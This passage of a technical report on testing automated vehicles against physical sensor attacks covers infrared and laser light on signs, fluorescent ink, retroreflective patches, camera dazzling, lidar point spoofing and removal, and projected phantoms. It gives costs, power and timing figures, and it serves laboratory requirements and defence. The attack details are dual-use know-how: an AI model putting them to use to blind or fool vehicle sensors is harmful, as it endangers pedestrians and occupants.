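Daylight contains a lot of near infrared, but white LED lamps emit almost none. To an unfiltered camera, an infrared lamp therefore stands out much more in a hall with 1,000 lux of LED light than in a car park with 1,000 lux of daylight. A laboratory has to measure the ambient irradiance in the emitter's wavelength band as well as the illuminance.

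### An infrared lamp for under $50

Zimmer and colleagues shone an infrared lamp through a patterned film onto road signs. With a 12 W lamp at 808 nm, the pattern remained clearly visible to the camera in ambient light of up to about 1,100 lux. An earlier 5 W lamp at 850 nm worked up to 300 lux. The ambient light limit rose 3.7-fold although the power rose only 2.4-fold, so something else must have contributed, perhaps the sensor's higher sensitivity at 808 nm or a smaller lit area. A limit set only in watts would not account for either factor.

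The equipment cost less than US$50, whereas infrared lasers cost thousands of dollars and infrared projectors cost tens of thousands. Price is therefore no longer a good reason to exclude infrared attacks from a requirement.

To simulate the attack, the researchers photographed signs with and without the lamp at 100 to 6,000 lux, measured how much the infrared light changed each colour channel, and applied these changes to stored images. The simulated attacker could submit images to the model and read its scores but did not know its inner workings. Each trial in the table is one image.

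| Ambient light | German speed limit read as the highest limit | German stop sign read as a speed limit | American stop sign read as a speed limit | Sign hidden from YOLOv8 | Sign hidden from Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 lux | 99.9% | 76.4% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 lux | 99.8% | 73.4% | 98.4% | 100% | 100% |
| 2,000 lux | 99.6% | 69.2% | 97.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 3,000 lux | 95.9% | 57.2% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
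| 4,000 lux | 62.7% | 15.1% | 59.3% | 95.4% | 91.9% |
| 5,000 lux | 10.4% | 1.3% | 25.8% | 84.5% | 56.3% |

In simulation, the attack's success rate barely changes up to 2,000 lux and then drops, most steeply when the attacker needs the system to misread a sign in one particular way. Hiding a sign from the system is easier and still works fairly often at 5,000 lux. The physical tests were done at about 1,000 lux, so they do not confirm the simulated results for brighter conditions.

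In these physical tests, the lamp stood 2 m from the sign. The camera, which had no infrared filter, stood 4 m in front of the sign and 2 m to the side, or 7 m in front for hiding attacks. The researchers tried ten patterns for each of five goals, counting each pattern as one trial. Indoors, every pattern worked. Outdoors, nine of the ten patterns meant to make the classifier report a lower speed limit worked, as did eight of the ten meant to make it report a higher one and all the patterns for the other three goals. The infrared in daylight may explain part of the difference, although the average illuminance was the same indoors and outdoors.

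The researchers also moved the camera between 4 and 9 m from the sign and between 1.5 and 2.5 m to the side. Success averaged more than 90 per cent in almost all configurations, but fell to 50 per cent for the higher speed limit when the camera was 5 m from the sign and 2.5 m to the side. At 1.5 m to the side, the lamp's reflection became more prominent as the camera moved back, and success fell to between 60 and 70 per cent at 7 m and beyond. A laboratory must therefore record the lamp's position relative to the camera as well as its distance from the sign.

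In the driving tests, the camera was mounted at the rear-view mirror of a car that approached from 30 m away. Depending on the attacker's goal, the attack succeeded in 80 to 99 per cent of frames at 10 km/h and in 84 to 98 per cent at 30 km/h. These results are for research models without spatial memorization.

Zimmer and colleagues propose a defence that counts the separate shapes in the sign image, because the pattern adds many edges. The defence reduced the attack's success rate to about 2 per cent with a stationary camera and 25 per cent from the moving car, where distant signs were too small to separate into shapes reliably.

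### Laser reflections and fluorescent ink

A laser beam spreads much less than a lamp's beam, so it keeps its irradiance over a greater distance. A 0.1 W beam that covers 100 cm² of a road sign produces 10 W/m² from 5 m away or, with suitable focusing, from 20 m. In *Invisible Reflections*, Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024) used infrared lasers to light parts of road signs. An early version of the paper reported a 100 per cent success rate against stop and speed limit signs. Because the sign is stationary, the attacker does not have to track a moving car's camera. Exposure limits for people's eyes, which also apply to reflected beams, separately constrain the laser's power.

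Laser light forms a grainy speckle pattern when it reflects off a surface, and Sato and colleagues used this pattern to detect 96 per cent of the attacks. The method does not work for the $50 lamp, because its light has no strong speckle. A requirement that covers infrared light therefore has to name lasers and lamps separately, even if their wavelength and irradiance are the same.

Yuan and colleagues used fluorescent ink, which is transparent until an ultraviolet lamp makes it glow. The glow is visible light, so it passes through an infrared filter. Its strength depends on the ultraviolet irradiance and the ink:

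emitted light = ultraviolet irradiance × share absorbed × quantum yield × (ultraviolet wavelength ÷ emitted wavelength).

The quantum yield is the number of photons emitted for each photon absorbed. The last factor accounts for the lower energy of the emitted photons.

Suppose a lamp 2 m from a 60 cm sign delivers 5 W/m² at 365 nm. The ink absorbs half of this, has a quantum yield of 0.6 and glows green at 520 nm. It emits about 1.05 W/m², or roughly 510 lumens per square metre. At 200 lux, white paint with a reflectance of 0.8 reflects 160 lumens per square metre, so the glow is about three times as strong. At 10,000 lux, the paint reflects 8,000 lumens per square metre and the glow adds 6 per cent.

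The published results fit this pattern because they were obtained in low light. Across ten models, Yuan and colleagues report success rates above 98 per cent for misreadings and appearing attacks, and at least 88 per cent for hiding attacks. *The Fluorescent Veil*, a later version of the study, uses the same ink-based method. Measuring such an attack requires an ultraviolet radiometer for the lamp and a luminance meter for the glow. A lux meter held against the sign measures incoming visible light, so it registers neither the lamp's ultraviolet light nor the sign's glow.

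### Patches that the victim's headlights switch on

Retroreflective material sends light back towards its source, which is why road signs look bright to drivers at night. In *Trapped by Their Own Light*, Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2025) put colour-matched retroreflective patches on signs. The approaching car supplies the light, so the attacker needs no emitter and does not have to be present.

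The coefficient of retroreflection is the luminance that a material returns for each lux it receives. A perfect matt white surface returns 1/π, or about 0.32. A material with a coefficient of 250 is about 785 times as bright under the same headlamp, so a few lux from the car can have the effect of several thousand lux from a projector:

equivalent added illuminance = π × coefficient × illuminance from the headlamp.

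The approval rules for headlamps help set an upper limit. UNECE's *Regulation No 112* (2014) covers headlamps with an asymmetrical dipped beam, whose light must not dazzle other drivers. Zimmer and colleagues used it to derive a maximum of about 22 lux on a sign 2 m high and 9 m away. Illuminance falls with the square of the distance, so this corresponds to an intensity of 22 × 9² ≈ 1,780 candela. If the intensity towards the sign stays the same, the headlamp delivers about 8 lux at 15 m and 1.5 lux at 35 m. The rule applies to each headlamp, so a pair could deliver up to twice as much.

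For ordinary paint, 8 lux is negligible, consistent with Zimmer and colleagues' finding that headlights did not noticeably affect their infrared attack. For the patch, it is equivalent to about 6,300 lux, slightly more than the example projector supplies. This equivalent level is seven times an ambient level of 900 lux and 1.6 times one of 4,000 lux.

Tsuruoka and colleagues tested the patches as daylight faded, with the camera 15 m from the sign. On a stop sign, with the YOLOv5 detector, the patches succeeded in 41.5 per cent of images at 1,170 lux, 85.9 per cent at 900 lux and 100 per cent at 530 lux, about ten minutes before sunset. On a 65 mph speed limit sign, they succeeded in over 90 per cent of images even at 4,000 lux.

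The actual gain also depends on the angle between the headlamp and the camera as seen from the sign, because the returned light is concentrated in a narrow cone around the lamp. For a camera 60 cm above the lamp, this angle is 0.7 degrees at 50 m and 2.3 degrees at 15 m. In driving tests at 5 to 25 km/h, the patches on the stop sign worked in 87 to 100 per cent of frames beyond 35 m, but in only 28 to 78 per cent between 15 and 20 m. Tsuruoka and colleagues attribute the weaker effect at close range to the steeper angles.

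Tests with two 2024-model production cars, a Toyota Yaris and a Nissan e-Note, provide stronger evidence. Each car drove past a Japanese 30 km/h sign 20 times at 5 km/h. The Yaris recognised the clean sign on 95 per cent of passes and the altered sign on 40 per cent. For the e-Note, recognition fell from 90 to 25 per cent, and its errors included a reading of 60 km/h. The reported attack success rates of 60 and 75 per cent include passes on which the cars might have missed a clean sign too, so the patches account for drops of 55 and 65 percentage points. In earlier tests on four commercial cars, every attack on a speed limit sign had failed.

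Total lumens are a poor way to specify the headlamp in such a test. Tsuruoka and colleagues simulated a lamp with 3,400 lumens and a spread angle of "5 radians", which is most of a full circle, so they presumably meant 5 degrees. At 5 degrees, their formula would give about 630 lux at 15 m, about 80 times the 8 lux derived from the headlamp rule. A real dipped beam sends most of its light onto the road. The laboratory should therefore use the vehicle's own headlamps, correctly aimed, and measure the light at the sign. A newer UN regulation, published on EUR-Lex, also covers dipped-beam headlamps, so the requirement has to name the rule under which the authority approved the lamps.

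Tsuruoka and colleagues suppressed the reflection with crossed polarising filters on the headlamp and the camera. The filters eliminated the attack on stop signs and reduced its success against a classifier on the speed limit sign from 100 to 25 per cent. Genuine signs also use retroreflective sheeting, so the filters could darken them at night. In this test the models still recognised every clean sign, but only from 15 m.

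### What the laboratory has to record

The five attacks need limits on different quantities, and an infrared filter stops only two of them.

| Attack | Effect of an infrared filter | Main limit on the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Visible projector | None | Added illuminance at the sign |
| Infrared lamp | Blocks most of the light | Irradiance and wavelength at the sign |
| Infrared laser | Blocks most of the light | Irradiance, wavelength and lit area |
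| Fluorescent ink | None | Ultraviolet irradiance and ink area |
| Retroreflective patch | None | Patch area and coefficient of retroreflection |

The requirement should set an absolute limit on the attacker's light and a separate range of ambient light in which the vehicle has to cope with it. A limit on the ratio of added to ambient light would not be enough, because on an unlit road at night even a weak torch can add a hundred times the ambient light, while at noon even a very powerful projector may add less than the ambient light.

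| Quantity | How to measure it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Illuminance at the sign, in lux | Lux meter flat against the sign face, with the emitter off and on | Gives the ambient and the added visible light |
| Sun position, in degrees | Height above the horizon and direction relative to the sign face | Determines whether direct sunlight reaches the sign or the lens |
| Headlamp state | Off, dipped or main beam, plus the lux each adds at the sign | Triggers retroreflective patches |
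| Irradiance, in W/m² | Radiometer for the emitter's wavelength band, with the emitter off and on | Covers infrared and ultraviolet light |
| Lit area, in cm² | Photograph with a scale, taken by a camera that detects the wavelength | Converts power into irradiance |
| Emitter distance and angle | Tape measure and protractor, from the sign | Affects irradiance and reflections towards the camera |

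The sun's position can affect the ambient light on a sign as much as the weather does. On a clear afternoon, a sign facing the sun might receive 80,000 lux, while one facing away receives 5,000 lux from the sky. The example projector's 6,000 lux would be 0.08 times the ambient light on the first sign and 1.2 times on the second. A test report that states only "daylight, clear sky" could describe either condition.

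## Lasers aimed at cameras and lidar

Attackers can shine projectors, lamps or infrared lasers on a sign, or they can aim a laser straight at a sensor on the vehicle. Aiming at the sensor wastes far less light, but the attacker has to hit an opening a few millimetres or centimetres wide on a moving car. The sensor responds only to light that enters this opening, so a limit on the laser's output means little without the beam's width and the distance.

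### From the emitter to the detector

A laser beam widens slowly as it travels. Beyond the first few metres,

beam radius = half the divergence angle in radians × distance.

The beam is brightest in the middle and has no sharp edge. By convention, its radius ends where the brightness has dropped to about 13.5 per cent of the central value. Soltani, Sarbazi and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Analysis for Laser-based Optical Wireless Communications*, give the power that passes through a round aperture in the centre of such a beam:

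power through aperture = output × (1 − e^(−2a²/w²)),

where a is the radius of the aperture and w the radius of the beam. If the beam is much wider than the aperture, this is close to output × 2a²/w², so doubling the distance quarters the power.

Take a steady green beam with an output of 5 mW and a divergence of 1 milliradian. Its radius is 5 mm at 10 m and 50 mm at 100 m. The example camera has a focal length of 6 mm, and at an aperture setting of f/2 its lens opening is 3 mm wide, so a is 1.5 mm:

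at 10 m: 5 mW × (1 − e^(−0.18)) = 0.82 mW

at 100 m: 5 mW × (1 − e^(−0.0018)) = 0.009 mW.

These figures assume perfect aim. If the centre of the beam misses a small aperture by a distance d, the power entering it is multiplied by e^(−2d²/w²). An error of 0.01 degrees is 1.7 cm at 100 m and reduces the power by 22 per cent. An error of 0.1 degrees is 17 cm, and practically no light enters the lens. A beam ten times as wide would lose the same 22 per cent at the larger error, but it would deliver only about a hundredth of the power. A requirement that limits the laser's output should therefore also state the divergence and the aiming error.

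The lens and any optical filter behind the aperture transmit only part of the light at the laser's wavelength. The transmitted light reaches the detector, which saturates when it gives its highest possible reading and can no longer register differences in brightness.

### Dazzling a camera

If the lens focuses the 0.009 mW it collects from a laser 100 m away onto 3 × 3 pixels, the irradiance there is about 110,000 W/m². The image of a white sign on an overcast day receives roughly 5 W/m². The nine pixels saturate, but they hide very little. Most of the harm comes from light that scatters in the lens and the windscreen. If 1 per cent of the laser light spreads evenly over the sensor, it adds 0.005 W/m² when the laser is 100 m away and 0.44 W/m² when it is 10 m away. At dusk, with 200 lux of ambient light, the image of the white sign receives 0.1 W/m². The glare is more than four times as bright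 as the sign when the laser is 10 m away, but only 5 per cent as bright at 100 m. Real glare is strongest around the laser spot, so an attacker can hide objects near the spot with less power than an even spread would require.

The published experiments with cameras are old and cover short distances. *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2020) summarizes two of them. In one, red lasers hid objects efficiently, but only from 0.5 to 2 m away. In the other, a laser pointed directly at the camera blinded it completely for about three seconds.

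Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, cite one of these experiments for the claim that the necessary power grows exponentially with distance. By the formula above, the power needed from a laser with a fixed divergence grows much more slowly, with the square of the distance. An attacker who moves from 10 m to 100 m needs about 100 times the power, which lasers on sale to the public can supply.

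Zhang and colleagues also tested a car detector on street photographs, adding bright discs to simulate the glare. The detector's average precision, a score that reflects both missed and false detections, fell from 84.62 to 61.53 per cent. Even the smallest disc was as tall as the picture, and the researchers did not measure how much laser power would produce glare of that size. A laboratory can establish this relationship by measuring the width of the glare at several levels of irradiance and ambient light.

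### How false echoes enter a lidar

After each pulse, a lidar waits briefly for the echo. The VLP-16, a rotating lidar used in most early attack studies, waits about 667 nanoseconds, long enough for an echo to return from 100 m away. A pulse of the right wavelength from another laser can register as an echo if it arrives during this time.

Real echoes are extremely weak. If a matt surface scatters a lidar pulse back, the receiver collects

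echo power = peak power × reflectance × (aperture radius ÷ distance)².

A lidar with a peak power of 10 W and a receiver 25 mm wide gets back about 0.3 microwatts from an object 50 m away with a reflectance of 0.5. The example beam, if it had the lidar's wavelength, would deliver 0.59 mW to the same receiver from 100 m, almost 2,000 times as much. Researchers have nevertheless used lasers with peak powers of 70 to 80 W, presumably because they needed that much power to insert false echoes while the receiver was pointing away from the attacker's laser, when little of its light gets in.

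Dazzling a camera, inserting lidar points and removing them depend on different properties of the laser.

| Parameter | Dazzling a camera | Inserting lidar points | Removing lidar points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average power | Main limit for a steady beam | Low, because the pulses are short | Rises with the pulse rate and heats the laser |
| Peak power | Matters little, because the sensor adds up light over the exposure | Must exceed the echo | Must exceed the echo |
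| Wavelength | Any that the filter and sensor pass | Must lie in the lidar's narrow band | Must lie in the lidar's narrow band |
| Pulse rate | None needed | Must match the lidar's firing sequence | Matches the lidar's, or far exceeds it |
| Synchronisation | None | Precise, if the points are to form a chosen shape | Precise, rough or none, depending on the method |
| Angular coverage | Width of the glare | Width of the false object | Width of the hidden area |

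### Removing an obstacle from the point cloud

Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022), in *You Can't See Me*, hid obstacles from a VLP-16 lidar by creating false echoes at very short range. Lidars usually keep only the strongest echo in each direction, so the false echo replaced the real one. The software then deleted the false echo because it discards points that are too close to be reliable. The limit was 40 cm in the VLP-16 itself and 90 cm in Apollo, a widely used driving software package.

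The attack covered a horizontal angle of 45 degrees and worked outdoors at up to 10 m. In tests with a robot and a car moving at about 5 km/h or less, it removed at least 90 per cent of the obstacle's points with a success rate of 92.7 per cent. It left an empty sector in the point cloud. A check for gaps wider than one degree detected the attack in all 611 recorded attack scenes and raised no false alarms in 75 clean ones.

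This method requires precise knowledge of when the lidar will fire. Many newer lidars randomly vary the interval between pulses, and some send pulses in pairs whose spacing serves as a "fingerprint". Manufacturers introduced both features to stop lidars from interfering with one another. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) examined how well these features work against attackers. They developed an attack called high-frequency removal, which sends pulses faster than the lidar does and needs no synchronisation. Each measurement then picks up a false pulse at a random moment, so the points of a real object scatter over random distances. This leaves no clean gap, so the check for empty sectors would probably miss the attack.

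They measured seven lidars at short range. The table leaves out one with a range of only 9 m.

| Lidar | Relevant feature | Points removed | Share removed within the affected angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | None | 5,358 | 78.1% |
| VLP-32c | Fires two pulses at once | 8,778 | 72.2% |
| Horizon | Random timing | about 19,200 | 79.9% |
| Helios | Random timing | 4,108 | 24.8% |
| XT32 | Fingerprint | 113 | 2.1% |
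| OS1-32 | Random timing, different wavelength | 28 | 43.8% |

The researchers had no suitable laser for the OS1-32, which works at 865 nm instead of 905 nm. Its result therefore reflects the wavelength mismatch, and an attacker with the right laser might do much better. The Helios's low share comes mainly from its unusually tall field of view. In the central part of that field, which contains the road users, the attack removed about as many points as on other models.

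Random timing gave much better protection against false objects. The attacker could insert a shape chosen in advance on only one of the seven lidars, the VLP-16. In simulations with a false car up to 14 m ahead, five detectors detected it in 80 to 100 per cent of scenarios without random timing, but in only 16 to 34 per cent on average with it. One detector design still detected the false car every time when trained on the nuScenes dataset, but only 10 per cent of the time when trained on Apollo's data. A laboratory therefore has to test the lidar together with the vehicle's own detector.

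### Attacks on a car at 60 km/h

All these experiments used stationary or very slow targets. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) built a system that tracks a lidar on an approaching car. They placed the system 2 m from the lane on a private road, with a pedestrian at the roadside 10 m in front of it. A person drove the car past at 10 to 60 km/h, four times at each speed.

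They also developed a removal attack for lidars with fingerprints. It sends pulses at a much higher rate, 15 to 24 million per second, so that some match the expected spacing. At such rates the laser overheats and loses peak power, so the attack fires only while the lidar is scanning the object. This requires rough synchronisation and limits the angle the attack can cover. On a stationary XT32, it removed 96 per cent of the points across 20 degrees but only 38 per cent across 60 degrees. Peak power, pulse rate and angular coverage depend on one another, so a requirement that combines the highest published value of each would describe a laser nobody has demonstrated.

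The next table gives the share of measurements in which the detector missed the pedestrian. The laser columns are for 60 km/h. The Horizon was attacked with ordinary high-frequency removal, and the AT128, which has a fingerprint, was attacked with the new version.

| Distance to the pedestrian | Horizon, no laser | Horizon, laser | AT128, no laser | AT128, laser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
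| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |

The result for the Horizon is strong because the attack hid the pedestrian completely until the car was too close to stop from 60 km/h. Stopping from that speed takes about 31 m with the half-second reaction and hard braking assumed earlier. For the AT128, the evidence is convincing only at longer distances, because between 20 and 30 m the detector missed the pedestrian just as often without the laser.

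The often-cited attack distance of 110 m is where the system started aiming. The measurements began only when the car was 70 m from the pedestrian, or about 80 m from the laser. Aiming was still difficult at this range. Between 20 and 30 m, the attack removed 97 per cent of the pedestrian's points with two beams and 63 per cent with one.

In a separate test, the researchers attacked a small vehicle driven by the open-source software Autoware. The vehicle failed to detect an inflatable car and hit it at up to 5 km/h. A false wall made the vehicle stop when it was travelling at 15 km/h. Nobody has yet shown such an attack crashing a self-driving car at road speed, because the test would be dangerous.

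Lasers can also disturb localization, in which a car finds its position by comparing its point cloud with a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports position errors of more than 4.2 m, wider than a typical lane, with three common algorithms on ground vehicles. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) reports a success rate of nearly 100 per cent on three algorithms in a real-world trial, but the lidar attacked was a VLP-16, a 2016 model without random timing or a fingerprint. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) still ranks high-frequency removal among the most effective lidar attacks. The defence it proposes uses the receiver's full signal, because the finished point cloud retains almost no trace of the real scene.

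### Laser classes and exposure limits

The international standard IEC 60825-1 classifies laser products by their risk to people. Class 1 is safe in all normal use. Class 2 covers visible lasers that are safe for up to 0.25 seconds, about the time people take to blink or look away. Class 3R carries a low risk, class 3B is likely to injure the eye, and class 4 can also injure skin. *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) lists upper limits for visible light of 5 mW for class 3R and 500 mW for class 3B.

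The class describes the product. The maximum permissible exposure (MPE) describes the light that reaches a person, so it also takes account of distance. It is the highest exposure that causes no injury, either immediately or later. Soltani and colleagues reproduce the 2014 edition's formula for a small source between 700 and 1,050 nm and exposures of 1 millisecond to 10 seconds:

MPE in J/m² = 18 × t^0.75 × 10^(0.002 × (wavelength in nm − 700)),

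where t is the exposure time in seconds. The last factor allows more energy at longer wavelengths. To check a beam, a laboratory averages the exposure over a circle 7 mm wide, the size of a wide-open pupil.

### Reworking a published safety calculation

Cao and colleagues include a safety calculation for their outdoor tests in an appendix. Their laser had a peak power of 70 W and emitted pulses 40 nanoseconds long, with at most 12,000 pulses in 0.25 seconds. The energy is

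per pulse: 70 W × 40 ns = 2.8 microjoules

in total: 12,000 × 2.8 microjoules = 33.6 millijoules.

At 905 nm, the wavelength factor is 10^0.41 = 2.57, so the limit is

18 × 0.25^0.75 × 2.57 = 16.4 J/m².

Dividing the total energy by this limit gives the smallest area over which the beam must spread.

| Quantity | As printed | Reworked |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure limit | 6.36 J/m² | 16.4 J/m² |
| Energy in the area formula | 2.8 microjoules | 33.6 millijoules |
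| Smallest safe area | 26.42 mm² | about 2,050 mm² |
| Smallest safe beam diameter | 11.6 mm | about 51 mm |

The printed limit omits the wavelength factor that the appendix includes in the formula. That omission errs on the safe side, but the energy error does not, because the area formula uses the energy of a single pulse and the printed area matches 60 pulses. Dividing one pulse's energy by 6.36 J/m² gives 0.44 mm². A circle of the printed area would be 5.8 mm wide, half the printed diameter.

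The appendix concludes that the tests were safe because the real beam was wider than 11.6 mm, but it does not state the width. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues list it as 2.54 cm. At that width, an eye that stayed in the beam for 0.25 seconds would receive about 66 J/m², four times the limit. This worst case assumes the highest number of pulses and does not mean that anyone was hurt.

The exposure time is also too short, because people look away from a dazzling visible beam but cannot see light at 905 nm. For a 10-second exposure at the same pulse rate, the beam would have to be about 74 mm wide. The standard sets a separate limit for single pulses, which the laboratory also has to check.

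### Whom the exposure limits bind

A test laboratory must keep its staff, the driver and passers-by below the MPE. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues closed off their road and gave people near the beam protective goggles. The limits also apply to lidar manufacturers, whose products routinely shine at pedestrians. A more complex fingerprint would need more pulses and thus more power, which is one reason existing fingerprints are simple. Attackers don't have to stay below the MPE, so a requirement that covers only eye-safe lasers reflects what the laboratory may do on a road, not what an attacker could do.

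Lasers pose risks specific to automated vehicles, even though one strong enough to injure eyes endangers every driver. A beam aimed at a lidar on the roof can pass above the people in the car, and they get no warning if the beam is infrared. A driverless car also has no driver to take over when the sensor fails.

Laser power has three possible ceilings: eye-safe output, the strongest laser consumers can easily buy, and the level at which the sensor is permanently damaged. For the first, the maximum permissible exposure (MPE) allows about 1 mW of visible light into the pupil for 0.25 seconds. For the second, Sugawara and colleagues bought laser pointers online and found that some labeled 5 mW emitted up to 1 W. The following table applies the example beam's divergence to three outputs.

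| Output | Camera lens at 10 m | Camera lens at 100 m | Pupil at 10 m | Pupil at 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mW (eye-safe) | 0.16 mW | 0.002 mW | 0.6 mW | 0.01 mW |
| 5 mW (pointer label) | 0.82 mW | 0.009 mW | 3.1 mW | 0.05 mW |
| 1 W (strongest pointer) | 165 mW | 1.8 mW | 625 mW | 9.8 mW |

The mislabelled pointer exceeds the exposure limit almost tenfold even at 100 m. At either distance, it sends 1,000 times as much light into the camera as the eye-safe laser does.

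Consumer availability is the best basis for the threat ceiling because it reflects what attackers can obtain. The market changes, so the requirement needs a date and a survey of products. Visible laser pointers do not represent lidar attacks, which need short infrared pulses and accurate tracking. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a system for such attacks with about $2,300 in parts, plus about $11,400 for general laboratory equipment and a laptop. *Light Commands* reports hitting a target 110 m away, but the target was a stationary microphone in a corridor.

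Above the damage threshold, the camera cannot recover, so the vehicle can only recognise the failure and stop safely. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that permanently damaged a camera but give no threshold. A manufacturer would have to measure the threshold by destroying a few cameras at each relevant wavelength.

### Reaching the threat ceiling on a bench

A sensor's response depends on the light at its aperture, and a laboratory can reproduce that light without the original laser or distance. At 100 m, the 1 W beam has an irradiance of about 255 W/m² at its centre. A uniform beam 1 cm wide produces the same irradiance with only 20 mW, and the laboratory can fully enclose both the beam and the camera. The test report gives the irradiance at the lens, the wavelength and the beam's angle. For lidar, the report must also include the peak power at the aperture, the pulse length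 and rate, and the type of synchronisation.

Tests on an enclosed bench cannot show how often an attacker would hit a moving car. The laboratory can measure this on a road with an eye-safe beam and a light detector next to the vehicle's sensor. It can then run the driving software in a simulation at 60 km/h, feeding it the attacked images or point clouds from the bench when the beam hit on the road and unattacked ones when it missed. The simulation has to keep the recorded order of hits and misses because, as with misread signs, consecutive misses can affect the vehicle differently from scattered ones.

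## How long an attack lasts and when it strikes

The order of hits and misses matters because a vehicle samples the road at intervals and usually waits for several samples to agree before it acts. Each step takes time, so an attack has to last long enough for the steps it depends on. A requirement that covers projectors, pulsed lights or lasers therefore needs limits in milliseconds as well as in lux or watts.

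The table lists seven of these times. The values for row readout and human flicker perception come from *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The exposure times are examples cited in *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026). The tracker settings are those used in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019).

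| Clock | Typical value | Attack whose shortest length it sets |
|---|---|---|
| Readout of one image row | 0.03 ms | Stripes from flickering light |
| Exposure | 0.04 to 50 ms | Pulsed light, and patterns drawn by moving light |
| Human flicker perception | 11 to 20 ms per cycle | None, but slower flicker is visible |
| Frame interval | 33 ms at 30 frames per second | Pushing an existing track off course |
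| Tracker confirmation | 200 ms (6 frames) | Projected signs and obstacles |
| Vehicle reaction | About 500 ms, as assumed earlier | False distances that trigger braking |
| Track deletion | 2 s (60 frames) | Hiding an object the car already tracks |

A very short flash may miss the camera altogether. For a small object in the picture, the chance that a flash at a random moment overlaps an exposure is roughly

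(on-time + exposure time) ÷ frame interval.

At 30 frames per second, a 5 ms flash overlaps a 1 ms exposure about 18 per cent of the time. It always overlaps a 33 ms exposure, but adds at most 15 per cent as much light as a steady lamp of the same brightness. An attacker using shorter flashes therefore needs more light or better timing.

### Objects that appear for a fraction of a second

In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested projected "phantoms" on two commercial driver-assistance systems, a Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630. According to Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, they began by projecting human figures onto the road and signs onto trees at night. The Tesla stopped for a phantom pedestrian, and the Mobileye device gave the driver a wrong speed limit. They then inserted a stop sign into a few frames of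 a billboard video.

Schneier on Security's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* reports that an image lasting 0.42 seconds reliably fooled the Tesla, while 0.125 seconds was enough for the Mobileye device. These figures measure how long the image had to be visible, and the car may have taken longer to react. Using similar figures, the security company Kaspersky calculated that a car at 60 km/h travels about 2 m in 0.125 seconds and almost 7 m in 0.4 seconds.

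*Demo* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2021) describes one billboard test in more detail. The researchers placed a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road and played an advertisement with a stop sign in nine consecutive frames, a duration they report as 500 ms. The Tesla stopped. Nine frames in 500 ms implies 18 frames per second, which is slow for a video. At 30 frames per second, nine frames would last only 300 ms. A laboratory should therefore measure the on-time with a light sensor rather than infer it from the video file. The tested hardware is old, so the durations are historical examples and not limits for current cars.

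### How many frames a projection fills

A tracker reports a new object only after the detector has found it in a set number of consecutive frames (*SlowPerception*, 2024). Suppose that number is five and the camera records 30 frames per second. A 125 ms projection lasts 3.75 frame intervals, so with short exposures it appears in only three or four frames and the tracker never confirms it. A 500 ms projection fills 15 frames, more than the five required.

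| Frames processed per second | Frames filled in 125 ms | Frames filled in 500 ms | On-time that always fills five frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 or 2 | 5 | 500 ms |
| 15 | 1 or 2 | 7 or 8 | 333 ms |
| 30 | 3 or 4 | 15 | 167 ms |
| 60 | 7 or 8 | 30 | 83 ms |

The Mobileye device accepted an image shown for 125 ms, so it must have needed fewer than five consecutive detections or processed more than 32 frames per second.

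A projection that fills five frames may produce fewer than five detections. If the detector has a 90 per cent chance of detecting the phantom in each frame, independently of the other frames, a projection lasting exactly five frames produces the five consecutive detections needed to pass the tracker 59 per cent of the time. Over 15 frames, the chance of at least one such run is 97 per cent. A longer projection helps the attacker mainly by giving more chances to complete a run.

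Removing an object that the car already tracks takes much longer. With the settings used by Jia and colleagues, the tracker keeps an object for 60 frames after its last detection. An attack with a 98 per cent chance of hiding the object in each frame, independent of the other frames, would hide it for 60 frames in a row only 30 per cent of the time.

Jia and colleagues found a faster way to mislead the tracker, which uses each object's estimated speed to predict its next position. They moved the detected box slightly to one side, which gave the track a false sideways speed. When the detector found the real object again, the object was too far from the predicted position for the tracker to match them. In 20 clips from a driving dataset, the attack needed two to three consecutive frames on average. With three frames, it succeeded nearly every time, while attacks that only removed the box succeeded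 at most 25 per cent of the time. A disturbance of 100 ms could leave a false track for up to 2 seconds and keep the real object out of the results for 200 ms. The experiment shows how the tracker responds to altered stored video, but not whether an attacker on the road could move the box so precisely.

### Stripes from flickering light

The GhostStripe attack by Guo and colleagues uses flickering light and the camera's rolling shutter to put stripes across a single frame. The camera they attacked, which is part of the reference design for the Apollo driving software, has 1,088 rows and takes 30 microseconds to read each one, so reading a whole frame takes 32.6 ms, almost the entire frame interval.

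Their camera had a focal length of about 4,000 pixels, so a 0.75 m sign 25 m away is 120 rows high, and the camera reads it in 3.6 ms. With a 1 ms exposure, each row averages the light over the time needed to read 33 rows, so the sign has room for only three or four distinct stripes. With a 10 ms exposure, each row averages the light for longer than the camera takes to read the whole sign, and the stripes largely disappear. The attack works best with the short exposures that cameras use in bright light, although daylight also reduces the lamp's contrast.

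People can see flicker at up to 50–90 cycles per second, depending on conditions. A lamp that came on once per frame, 30 times per second, would visibly flicker, so the attacker's light has to change faster to go unnoticed.

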